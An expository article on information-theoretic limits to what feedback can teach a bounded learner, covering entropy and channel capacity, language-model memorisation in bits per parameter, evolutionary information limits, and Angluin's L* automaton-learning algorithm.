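# How much information outside feedback and oversight can add to a learner of limited capacity

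## What it means to add information to a limited learner

A learner, in the broad sense shared by information theory and machine learning, is anything whose internal state changes in response to what reaches it, so that it behaves differently afterwards. Examples include a pupil, a computer program that adjusts millions of numbers, and a population of organisms under selection. Every real learner is a *bounded learner*, meaning that it has limited memory and computing time and takes in only part of what reaches it. Much of what it learns comes from an *outside source*, which is anything that supplies feedback the learner did not produce, such as a teacher who marks answers, a program that checks them, or an environment in which some organisms die and others breed.

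How much an outside source of feedback or oversight can add to a learner depends on what the source knows, how much of that reaches the learner, how much the learner can keep, and whether the content was new to it. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, published in 1948, supplies units for the first three. The fourth is harder to measure, because a fact can follow from what the learner already knows even when the learner can't work it out.

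### Bits, and how many get through

The unit is the *bit*: the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An answer that anyone could have guessed carries less. If an outcome has probability p, finding out that it happened yields log₂(1/p) bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 yields 1 bit and an outcome with probability 1/1,024 yields 10. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X is the average of this figure over its possible outcomes:

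H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

The entropy of a random variable X is the smallest average number of bits needed to report its value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A toss of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so a long record of its tosses can be compressed to less than a tenth of its length.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. If H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known, then the mutual information is I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). Swapping X and Y gives the same value.

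The *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures, in bits, how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence D(P ‖ Q) is the average number of extra bits per outcome used when data that follow distribution P are compressed with a code suited to distribution Q. The mutual information between X and Y equals the average KL divergence between what one should believe about Y after seeing X and what one should have believed before (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022, *Deciding What to Model*), so it measures how much a message X changes beliefs about Y on average.

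Most sources make mistakes, and *channel capacity* is the most information, per use, that a noisy means of communication can carry. Take an adviser who answers yes-or-no questions and gets a fraction e of them wrong, at random. Let X be the true answer and Y the adviser's. The information that gets through is H(Y) − H(Y | X). Given the true answer, the only uncertainty left in Y is whether the adviser slipped this time, and that has the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability e:

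H(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e))

H(Y) is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when yes and no are equally likely, so the capacity is 1 − H(e).

For e = 0.3, the two terms of H(e) are 0.521 and 0.360, which add up to 0.881, so the capacity is about 0.12 bits. An adviser who is right seven times in ten therefore needs more than eight answers to deliver as much information as a perfect adviser delivers in one. The KL divergence between the learner's beliefs before an answer (50–50) and after it (70–30) is also 0.12 bits. Raising the adviser's accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent more than quadruples the capacity, to 0.53 bits. The capacity is zero at e = 0.5 and returns to a full bit at e = 1, because a learner who knows that the adviser is always wrong can reverse every answer.

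The formula assumes that the learner knows e and that each error is independent of the last. If an adviser gives the same wrong answer every time a question is repeated, the errors are not independent, and the learner gains nothing by asking again.

### What processing cannot add

Suppose a message Y reaches the learner about some source X, and the learner works on it (rewords it, averages it, broods on it) to get Z. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

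I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the *data processing inequality*. Sharpening a blurred photograph may make a face easier to recognise, but the sharpened picture holds no more information about the face than the blurred one did. A second photograph can add information, because it goes back to X. The result does not depend on measuring information in bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Learning*, Alabdulmohsin (2014) replaces the KL divergence with the total variation distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, and obtains a "learning capacity" that obeys its own data processing inequality.

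Shannon's measures apply to quantities with probabilities attached. For a single fixed object, such as one particular string of digits, the counterpart is *Kolmogorov complexity*: K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, with no limit on running time. It obeys a similar rule, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state as

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

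This holds because the shortest program that outputs x can pass its output to the shortest program that computes f, and together they form a program for f(x). The constant c covers the code that joins them. So applying a procedure with a short description to an object with a short description never yields an object that needs a long one. The first billion digits of π look patternless, but their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because a short program prints them.

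Both theorems suppose an observer with unlimited computing time. In Shannon's theory, if Z is a function of Y then H(Z | Y) = 0, however long the function takes to compute. Kolmogorov's definition also ignores running time. This omission matters a great deal for anything that has to finish computing by a deadline, as cryptography shows. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random key of k bits into a long string of n bits that no fast test can distinguish from true coin tosses. The Shannon entropy of the output is k. Finzi and colleagues prove that the effective entropy is almost n for an observer limited to polynomial time (roughly, one whose computing time grows at a moderate rate with the length of the string). The existence of such generators is a conjecture, but modern cryptography relies on it.

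### Storage, computing time and uptake

Three separate limits affect what a learner can get from a message. *Storage* is how many bits it can hold at once. *Computing time* is how many steps it can take to work out consequences. *Uptake* is how much of a message it absorbs each time it receives the message.

A source can work around two of these limits. A teacher can give a pupil a result that the pupil had no time to derive, or repeat a lesson that the pupil only half caught. But a source cannot work around the limit on storage. A memory of n binary cells has 2ⁿ possible states, so its entropy is at most n bits, and its mutual information with anything in the world cannot exceed its entropy. The learner can therefore hold at most n bits, however much the source knows and however often it repeats itself.

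A neural network stores what it learns in adjustable numbers called parameters. The most information it can hold is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits needed to write each one (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024, *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*). A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can therefore hold at most 16 billion bits.

Trained networks store far less than that. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of random tokens. A token is the unit that a language model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one. Random strings contain no pattern, so a model can predict one only if it has stored it. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. If a trained model assigns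 a string the probability p, a compression program using the model can encode the string in log₂(1/p) bits. The number of bits this saves, compared with 704, counts as memorised.

The models memorised small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the total amount memorised stopped rising at a level roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for models with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the storage for each parameter increased the amount memorised by less than a tenth. Morris and colleagues give 3.6 as their overall estimate. They call their measurements a lower bound because gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains these models, may not find the best possible settings.

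Later measurements roughly agree on a few bits per parameter but differ on the exact figure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the earlier results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string test while updating every weight of a model with 2.2 million parameters, and got 3.95 bits, close to the original result. When they froze the model and trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. At equal size, adapters on the layers that process each position separately stored about one and a half times as much as adapters on the attention layers, which combine information across positions. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found only about 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer networks that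 had to memorise random labels.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that capacity grows in proportion to parameters. They trained networks on random facts of the form (subject, relation, object) and searched for the narrowest network that could recall every fact. Across datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a modestly wider network could store many more.

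That result is weaker evidence against the few-bits figure than it sounds. The largest dataset contains about 700,000 bits, and the network that stored it had 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each entity. Even at 32 bits each, those parameters could hold fewer than 150,000 bits, so the table, which made up 99 per cent of the network, must have held most of the facts. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes, with signs of levelling off.

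In the same experiments, uptake appears as the gap between what a network could hold and what it has stored so far. Basareh and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that networks stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after seeing each fact 100 times. In the adapter study, readings after 16,000 training steps were 14 to 34 per cent lower than after 256,000, and the gains shrank with each doubling of the steps. A learner that stores information slowly can therefore appear full if its training is short.

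The two limits also interact. Song and Ye found that the time a network needs to memorise a dataset grows exponentially with the fraction of the network's capacity that the dataset would fill. By their empirical fit, a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. They did not test datasets that fill much more than half.

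### Choosing what to keep

Once storage is the limit, a learner given more input can only choose what to keep. Morris and colleagues mention a language model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters, whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. If 3.6 bits per parameter held at that size, several hundred times larger than the models in their random-string test, the model's capacity would be 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of the text's size on disk. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the model couldn't store all of it.

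Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. Models given more text than they could memorise held less about particular passages and predicted unseen text better. The researchers theorise that a model without room for each passage has to store what many passages have in common.

Shannon's *rate-distortion theory* describes the best possible performance of a learner with too little capacity to keep the whole truth. Let X be the truth and Z the simplified version that the learner keeps, and let a distortion function score how bad it is to have Z in place of X. The distortion-rate function D(R) is the lowest average distortion that any scheme can reach if Z carries at most R bits about X.

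Suppose a learner that can store 500 bits hears the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses and must later recite them. If it stores the first 500 and guesses the rest, it gets a quarter of the total wrong on average. The best schemes spread the error over the whole sequence and, for long sequences, get only about 11 per cent wrong. This figure comes from the same expression as the adviser's capacity. Keeping the error rate down to e takes 1 − H(e) bits per toss; the learner has half a bit per toss, and H(0.11) is almost exactly one half. No scheme does better, so a teacher cannot get the learner below this error rate by supplying a different one.

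Arumugam and Van Roy extend the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and tries to get more of them. They consider an agent that can "acquire and retain exactly R bits" about its environment. In their example, the environment consists of many separate, parallel processes. The first can give a reward of up to 1 per step, the second up to 1/2, and the hundredth up to 1/100. A standard learning method keeps trying to identify all of them. An agent with little capacity does better to learn the first few and ignore the rest, which hardly affect its total reward.

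Their guarantee concerns regret, which is the reward the agent loses, compared with perfect play, over K episodes of S steps each. This description follows the restatement in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022).

expected regret ≤ √(Γ K R) + 2K(S + 1) √D(R)

Here Γ is a cap on the squared loss that the agent accepts per bit of information it gains. The first term is the loss from learning the simplified environment. It grows with the square root of K, so its average per episode shrinks toward zero. The second term is the loss from having simplified. It grows in proportion to K, so its average per episode stays the same, and no learning method can reduce D(R) at a given capacity. More capacity raises the first term and lowers the second. Together they give an upper bound on the agent's loss, which assumes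 that a finite Γ exists, a question Arumugam and Van Roy leave to later work.

An outside source does not change R, but it can change which R bits the agent holds. For example, a short hint that the first process yields a hundred times as much reward as the hundredth saves the agent from having to discover this itself and from wasting storage on the low-reward processes in the tail.

### Two senses of "new"

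A message can be true, arrive intact, fit in memory and still add nothing, because the learner had it already. Let T be the target, the thing that the learner wants to know, M the message, and L everything the learner holds. The message is *new in the Shannon sense* if it removes uncertainty about the target that L leaves open:

I(T; M | L) = H(T | L) − H(T | M, L) > 0

If L already determines T, then H(T | L) is zero and no message can add information about T. This is correct for an observer with unlimited computing time, but often not for a bounded learner. For example, cryptographers use one-way functions, which are quick to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. The product determines the two primes, so their entropy given the product is zero, but someone who knows the product may still be unable to find either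 prime in a lifetime of trying.

A message is new in a second, *computational* sense if the learner could not have worked out its content in the computing time it has. Anything new in the Shannon sense is also new in this sense, since no amount of computing would have produced it. The computational sense also covers facts that follow from what the learner already has but would take it too long to derive.

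Consider a learner that holds the number 8051, knows ordinary arithmetic and has time for ten trial divisions. It hears three messages.

The first message is that a coin has just landed heads. The coin has nothing to do with 8051, so the message carries one full bit that no calculation could have supplied, which makes it new in both senses.

The second message is that 83 divides 8051. This follows from arithmetic, so the message carries zero bits. But the learner tries the primes in order and has to stop after the tenth, which is 29, while 83 is the twenty-third. The message is therefore new to the learner only in the computational sense. The learner can confirm it with a single division, 8051 / 83 = 97.

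The third is that 8051 is odd. The last digit shows as much, and the message is new in neither sense.

Bits are a poor measure of how much these messages help a learner find the factors. The message 83 completes the task but scores zero bits, while the coin toss, which doesn't help at all, scores highest. A better measure of what 83 adds is the effort it saves, which here is 22 of 23 divisions. Message length doesn't measure that effort either, since 83 takes seven binary digits to write however long the search for it would have been. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure for bounded learners, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure, in bits, that an observer with a given computing budget can extract from data.

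Newness in the computational sense is also less stable than newness in the Shannon sense. The second message stops being new if the learner has time for 23 divisions, or if it knows a better method. Since 8051 is 90² − 7², a learner that can factor a difference of squares gets (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97 without trial division. A claim that a learner "could not have found" something therefore needs to state how much computation the learner had and give some reason to think that no shortcut fits within that limit. For small numbers, there is often a shortcut. For a well-chosen product of two 300-digit primes, no publicly known method finds the factors in a feasible time, though a computer can check a proposed factor in well under a second.

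## Natural selection: how fast an environment can write information into a genome

A genome stores the instructions for building an organism as a sequence of DNA bases. There are four kinds of base, so each position can hold 2 bits, and the human genome, with about 3 billion bases, can hold at most 6 billion bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) point out in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that it probably holds far less, because much of the sequence is to some degree random.

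In the terms used so far, the genome of a species is a bounded learner and the environment is its outside source. Mutation changes letters at random, whether or not a change helps. Selection, in which some variants leave more offspring than others, supplies information about which changes to keep. Some of that information, such as which predators live nearby, is new in the Shannon sense. The rest is new only in the computational sense. For example, whether an altered protein still folds follows from its sequence and the laws of chemistry, but a genome has no means of computing it.

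Researchers have asked how many bits a species can gain per generation, and how many it can keep when every round of copying adds errors. Their answers differ by factors of thousands, partly because they measure information differently.

### One bit for each halving

Suppose two parents have 16 offspring and only 2 live to breed. Selection keeps one in eight, which amounts to log₂(16/2) = 3 bits. Motoo Kimura, a population geneticist, argued in 1961 that a species gains at most 1 bit in the time its population takes to double. In 1995 Robert Worden proposed a general limit of about log₂(n/2) bits per generation for a species whose couples have n offspring on average.

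If organisms reproduce asexually and one offspring in eight survives, a variant's share of the population can grow at most eightfold per generation, even if every survivor carries it. A variant that starts in 1 organism out of 512 therefore needs at least three generations to take over. Its spread amounts to log₂ 512 = 9 bits of information, or at most 3 bits per generation. This limit applies to the species as a whole, so all the traits under selection share it.

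Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates the limit and the measure behind it, which he calls genetic information in the phenotype (an organism's observable body and behaviour). This measure rises as the traits of a species become more narrowly specified. A species gains 1 bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or if the spread of its body weights halves. Worden estimates that animals with brains have gone through 100 million generations. If the nervous system gained a tenth of a bit in each, the design of a brain contains at most about 10 million bits (just over a megabyte).

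Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, used the same limit to estimate how much a genome can hold. He started from the principle "one mutation, one death". In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 organisms before it causes a death, so mild mutations cause as many deaths as severe ones. Every letter that matters therefore needs the same amount of selection to protect it. Yudkowsky assumed 1 bit of selection per generation for mammals and one copying error per 100 million letters, and concluded that selection could protect at most 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per letter.

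### What recombination changes

The physicist David MacKay had already disputed the one-bit limit in a 1999 preprint and a 2003 textbook. His argument depends on recombination, the mixing of two parents' genomes in their offspring. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome is a string of G bits, each in a good or a bad state, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the fitter half survives.

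If the bits start at random, organisms have G/2 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. The fitter half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the whole population, so one round of selection adds about 0.4√G good bits, or about 4,000 for a genome of 100 million bits. When the survivors mate, recombination leaves the average unchanged but restores much of the variation that selection removed, so the next round can add a similar amount. Without recombination, all new variation has to come from mutation, and MacKay found that the population then gains only about 1 bit per generation.

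Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check his 25-megabyte figure, and the results contradicted it. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, and the fitter half of the children became the next parents. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, rewrote the program and ran it with 1,000 organisms and genomes of 1,000 letters. The number of letters that selection could protect grew with the inverse square of the error rate, whereas Yudkowsky had predicted that it would grow with the inverse. At an error rate of 0.005 per letter, Yudkowsky's argument implies that selection can protect about 200 letters, but about 947 of the 1,000 stayed correct in Dai's simulation.

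According to a summary of the discussion on the forum LessWrong, the calculation was wrong because one death can remove many mutations, even if removing each mutation requires a death. The organisms that die tend to carry more mutations than average. If organisms mate at random and carry m harmful mutations on average, the number varies between them by about √m, so removing the half with the most mutations lowers the average by around √m. A genome of G letters with an error rate of u per letter receives Gu new mutations per generation, while selection can remove at most about √G, so the two balance when G is around 1/u². With one error per 100 million letters, that is 10¹⁶ letters, over a million times the length of the human genome. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation but still held that evolution is slow, because species do not visibly gain thousands of bits per generation.

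MacKay and Worden disagree partly because they count different things. Dai illustrated this with a puzzle about a pupil who must take a test of 100 true-or-false questions and knows none of the answers. A friend who has seen the answers can send her one bit. If he uses it to tell her the answer to one question, her expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If he tells her whether most of the answers are "true" or "false", she can give that answer to every question, and her expected score rises to about 54. One bit can therefore add about four correct answers, so a correct answer, which is MacKay's unit, can correspond to much less than a bit.

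The difference matters most at the start. In MacKay's model, with a genome of a million bits, a very large population and breeding that completely reshuffles the genomes, the first round of selection adds 400 good bits. This raises the chance that any given bit is good from 50 to 50.04 per cent. Measured by how far these odds depart from a fair coin's, the whole genome has gained less than half a bit of information.

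But the gain accelerates, and all million bits would reach their good state in about 2,000 generations, an average of 500 bits per generation. If each bit affected its own visible trait, Worden's measure would also rise by a million bits. His limit for a population that loses half its offspring is 2,000 bits over the same period. The dispute therefore depends on whether real fitness works as it does in MacKay's model, not on the choice of units.

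Worden replied in 2022 that it does not. He calls it absurd to assume that fitness is a sum of independent contributions. Whether a protein works depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes. In an eye or a brain, a single missing connection can make the rest useless. He concludes that fitness is at the very least a product of many terms, so it is zero if any one of them is zero.

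This objection is strong for indispensable parts but weak for everything else. MacKay's model uses only the ranking of organisms, and multiplying positive numbers gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. Multiplication is therefore a problem only when one of the terms falls to zero or the effect of one gene depends on another. Hledík and colleagues note that many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, which suits MacKay's model.

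Worden also gives the example of a species evolving a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent. He divides this into ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2 per cent. A 4-bit change is present by chance in 1 organism out of 16, and takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. But this assumes that each stage must wait for the one before. If the stages worked independently, recombination would let all ten spread at once, and the rate would be ten times higher. Worden acknowledges that neither this argument nor the mathematics in his 1995 paper is rigorous.

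### A limit that holds with or without sex

Hledík and colleagues start from a definition of information that covers all of these models. If evolution ran many times from the same starting point, an outcome U would have one probability distribution with selection and another without it. The information that selection has supplied, written D(U), is the KL divergence between these two distributions.

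If selection fixes n letters of DNA and leaves the rest to chance, every run ends with the same n letters and D is 2n bits. A letter that selection only makes more likely contributes a fraction of a bit.

The outcome can be the state of the whole population (the share of each genotype, or version of the genome), the genome of one random individual, or one of that individual's traits. D is largest for the population and smallest for the trait. This ordering is related to the data processing inequality, since neither a genome drawn from a population nor a trait built from that genome can show more of selection's effect than the population does. A limit on D for the population therefore also limits how much selection can shape individuals' traits.

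To derive the limit, take the states of the population in two successive generations, Xₜ and Xₜ₊₁. The KL divergence of the pair splits in two ways:

D(Xₜ) + D(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) = D(Xₜ₊₁) + D(Xₜ | Xₜ₊₁)

The last term cannot be negative, so

D(Xₜ₊₁) − D(Xₜ) ≤ D(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ)

The left side is the information gained in one generation. The right side is how much one round of selection changes the probabilities for the next generation, given the present generation.

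That amount depends on how organisms become parents. Without selection, the chance that a newborn's parent has genotype g is simply the genotype's share of the population, x_g. With selection it is x_g w_g, where w_g is relative fitness, the expected number of offspring divided by the average. The KL divergence between these two ways of choosing a parent is what Hledík and colleagues call the cost of selection:

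C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

A population of N newborns involves kN such choices. Here k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which both parents undergo selection. The choices are independent, so their divergences add up. Mutation and the mixing of genomes work the same way with or without selection, so they can't increase the total. The result is

information gained per generation ≤ kN × (average cost of selection)

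The early limits correspond to the cost, C, here. C is 1 bit if half of the population breeds and 3 bits if one organism in eight does. The new limit is kN times as high as the early ones.

How close a species comes to the limit depends on the strength of selection. Suppose a helpful mutation appears in one member of an asexual population of 100. Without selection, its descendants would eventually take over with a probability of 1/100. The strongest possible selection lets only the mutant breed, so its descendants take over in one generation. This raises the probability from 1/100 to 1, a gain of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The cost of selection is also 6.6 bits, so the population gains 1 bit per unit of cost. The limit would have allowed 664 bits. The gain is much smaller because selection fixed all 100 choices of parent, but together these choices settled only whether the mutant's line takes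 over.

Weak selection wastes much less. The number of the mutant's descendants rises and falls mostly by chance over many generations, while small advantages at many births gradually shift the odds of the final outcome. As selection gets weaker, the information gained per unit of cost approaches N bits. Strong selection still gains more information in total, but most of its cost goes into changing the path the population takes to its final state. The term D(Xₜ | Xₜ₊₁), which the derivation drops, measures this loss. Hledík and colleagues attribute the stricter limits of Kimura and Worden to models that left out chance.

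With an effective population of 10,000, two selected parents per birth and a cost of 0.03 bits, humans could in theory gain 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, this would add up to a tenth of the genome's maximum information content. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changes in the environment could have reversed earlier gains.

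### What mutation erases

Selection must continue just to maintain the information already in a species' genome, because copying errors push every letter back toward randomness. Hledík and colleagues have no general limit for maintenance, but they work out the simplest case, a single locus (a position in the genome) that can hold either a better or a worse variant. Selection keeps the better variant more common than it would be by chance, and they calculate how many bits this maintains for each bit of cost per generation.

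If selection is strong, it removes each harmful mutation as soon as it appears, and maintains about 0.69/u bits per unit of cost, where u is the error rate. This agrees with an older result by the chemist Manfred Eigen, who argued that a genome much longer than 1/u letters accumulates errors faster than selection can remove them. If selection is weak, the figure is

N / (u(1 + 4Nu))

For rare mutations this is about N times higher than 1/u. But under weak selection each locus holds only a small fraction of a bit, so a genome needs many such loci to hold much information.

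To test whether the fractions add up, Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 loci each, free recombination, and an error rate of 0.0005 per locus. Each better variant raised fitness by 1 per cent, and these effects multiplied across loci. The genomes started at random, with about 500 better variants each. They let the population settle for 5,000 generations, then tracked the number of better variants for another 200,000.

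The population held 88 bits of information in this trait, at a cost of only 0.0012 bits per generation. That is about 71,000 bits per unit of cost, close to the 74,000 that the formula gives. Each locus held less than a tenth of a bit, which means it had the better variant about two times in three. An observer could learn little from any single locus, but chance would almost never produce a genome with that many better variants. The 88 bits are the amount selection maintained against mutation, not a rate of gain.

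The efficiency disappears when selection is strong. In a larger simulation with 10,000 loci, selection of around 0.1 bits per generation or more made loci interfere with each other, because a good variant could be lost along with bad ones in the same genome. Without recombination, the population held less information at any given strength of selection.

Chris Watkins reached a similar conclusion earlier in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), which treats breeding as a noisy channel. In his thought experiment, a geneticist named Alice is in prison and can communicate with her colleague Bob only by breeding flies. She encodes a message in her choice of which flies may breed, and after many generations she releases them. Bob catches one, reads its genome and decodes the message. The channel capacity is the most information about Alice's rule for choosing that Bob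 can get from a single fly's genome. Watkins limits Bob to one fly because the instructions for building an organism must be present in every member of the species.

In the model, Alice picks an ideal genome of G binary letters, and in each generation she breeds the half of the flies that match it best. Let p be the share of letters that match. Selection raises p by about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/G), and mutation lowers it by 2u(p − ½). For a very long genome the two balance at

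p − ½ ≈ 0.2/(u√G)

Each letter then carries about 2.9 × (p − ½)² bits. Multiplying by G letters gives a total of roughly 0.115/u² bits, whatever the length of the genome. If the error rate u is one in a thousand, the total is about 115,000 bits. At that error rate, selection can keep an exact copy of a genome only if it has no more than about 700 letters, which hold about 700 bits.

The long genome works like an error-correcting code, which preserves the whole message even though each letter is unreliable. This requires sexual reproduction and a population larger than about 1/(4u), or 250 in this example. Without recombination, the capacity is only on the order of log(N)/u, so an asexual population would have to be astronomically large to match a sexual one. Watkins does not know whether organisms evolve such diffuse codes, or whether developing organisms could decode them. He expects that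 some parts of the genome must be exact, and Eigen's limit of about 1/u still applies to those.

### Whether the environment has enough to teach

These limits all concern how information is transferred and stored. Another limit may come from its source, the environment. *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* (Krakauer, 2011) treats natural selection as a sorting device like Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. In this account, selection can sort no more finely than the environment distinguishes, and Krakauer concludes that organisms cannot be more complex than their selective environment.

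He measures complexity as the mutual information between genomes and environments, which can't exceed the entropy of the environments. Letters that make no difference to survival drift toward randomness and carry no information about the environment. This would explain why parasites lose genes. If the host always supplies a certain enzyme, the parasite no longer benefits from making it.

Krakauer also derives a maximum genome length of about 1/u, which is compatible with Watkins's 1/u² because the two results apply to different problems. Krakauer calculates when an exact copy of the best genome can persist without recombination. Watkins lets the letters vary and calculates how much information a typical genome contains about the selection that produced it.

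A harder problem for Krakauer's claim is that the mutual information between genome and environment is zero unless the environment could have been different. In the simulation with 1,000 loci, the environment favoured the same variants throughout, so its entropy was zero and so was the mutual information. Yet the population held 88 bits by the measure of Hledík and colleagues, which compares evolution with and without selection in the same environment. Krakauer's claim holds as a limit on how much a genome can reveal about which of several possible environments shaped it, but not on how far a single, unchanging environment can push a species away from what chance would produce.

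It also doesn't limit how much of a genome has a function. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, made this point against Yudkowsky's original post. Suppose a program grows mostly by random changes, and someone may choose at most K of its bits. The chosen bits interact with the random ones, so far more than K bits of the finished program could do something useful. Yudkowsky answered that selection must still protect every useful letter of DNA from copying errors, however it arose. Aaronson accepted this as a stronger argument, but suggested that error-correcting codes might offer a way around it.

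Krakauer allows that the ceiling can rise, because organisms alter their surroundings and so create new selection pressures on themselves. In his simplest model, a population that begins with N variants and ends with one gains log₂ N bits through the loss of all the other variants. An animal that learns can gain information without dying, by discarding failed behaviours. Krakauer shows that standard models of imitation, learning from reward and updating beliefs on evidence have the same mathematical form as selection among variants. He argues that what an animal learns from reward likewise cannot exceed the complexity of the reward signal. For machines trained on rewards, the corresponding quantity is the number of bits per episode.

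## A teacher who answers questions: learning a finite automaton

Unlike natural selection, which acts only on the variants that chance supplies, a learner that can ask questions chooses which facts to hear about, and this can save it an enormous amount of computing. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns any finite automaton (a simple kind of machine, defined below) by questioning a teacher, in time polynomial in the size of the automaton. If standard cryptography is secure, no algorithm can learn them that quickly from random labelled examples, even though the examples contain enough information.

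### The automaton and the two questions

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a finite number of states that reads a string one letter at a time. It consists of an alphabet, a set of states, a start state, a rule that gives the next state for each state and letter, and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last letter. For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can accept exactly the strings with an even number of a's. It starts in "even", which is its accepting state. Each a switches the state, and each b leaves it unchanged.

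The learner knows the alphabet but not the states or the rule. It can ask the teacher two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner names a string and the teacher answers whether the target automaton accepts it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents a complete automaton as its guess. The teacher either confirms the guess or returns a *counterexample*, a string that one of the two automata accepts and the other rejects.

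L* relies on the fact that two strings must lead to different states if adding the same ending to both produces one string that the target accepts and one that it rejects. The learner keeps a list of access strings, one for each state it has discovered, and a list of test endings. The steps below follow the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, lecture notes that present a slightly streamlined version of the algorithm.

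Suppose the target accepts the strings with an even number of a's. Both lists start with only the empty string, written ε. The learner asks about ε, and the target accepts it. The learner then asks about the one-letter extensions of ε. The target accepts b, so b seems to lead back to the same state as ε. It rejects a, so a leads to a new state and joins the access strings. The learner extends a next, and the target accepts aa, like ε, and rejects ab, like a. Every extension now matches a known state, so the learner can draw an automaton with two states, in which a switches between them and b leaves the state unchanged. The teacher confirms that this automaton is correct. The learner has used five membership queries and one equivalence query.

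This target was so simple that the learner never needed a counterexample. The Oxford notes also work through a harder one, which accepts a string if its number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The target rejects ε, a and b, so the learner's first guess has one state and accepts nothing. The teacher returns the counterexample bbb. If b and ε led to the same state, as the guess assumes, the target would accept bb as well as bbb. The learner asks about bb, and the target rejects it. The ending bb therefore distinguishes b from ε, and the learner has found a second state.

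The learner's next guess has two states but still accepts nothing, and the teacher returns bbb again. This reply gives the learner no new information, because it already knew that the target accepts bbb and could have tested its guess on that string. The learner finds a third state by tracing bbb through the new guess, and a fourth through further membership queries. The teacher then confirms its third guess.

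Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a target with n states takes at most n equivalence queries. If the alphabet has k letters and the longest counterexample has ℓ, the number of membership queries is at most

n log₂ ℓ + n²(1 + k)

The first term comes from a binary search through each counterexample for the point where the guess goes wrong. With 100 states, two letters and counterexamples of up to 1,000 letters, the learner needs at most 100 equivalence queries and about 31,000 membership queries. Angluin's 1987 version stores every prefix of each counterexample, so its number of membership queries grows as ℓn². *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) gives a method whose query bound does not depend on ℓ.

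### Why the learner needs both questions

An automaton that accepts only one string, 20 binary digits long, has just 22 states. But a learner restricted to membership queries can do no better than try strings one at a time, and may hear "no" 1,048,575 times before it is certain which one is accepted. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) recounts Edward Moore's proof that no finite number of membership queries is enough if the learner knows no upper limit on the number of states, because a larger automaton could always agree with every answer so far.

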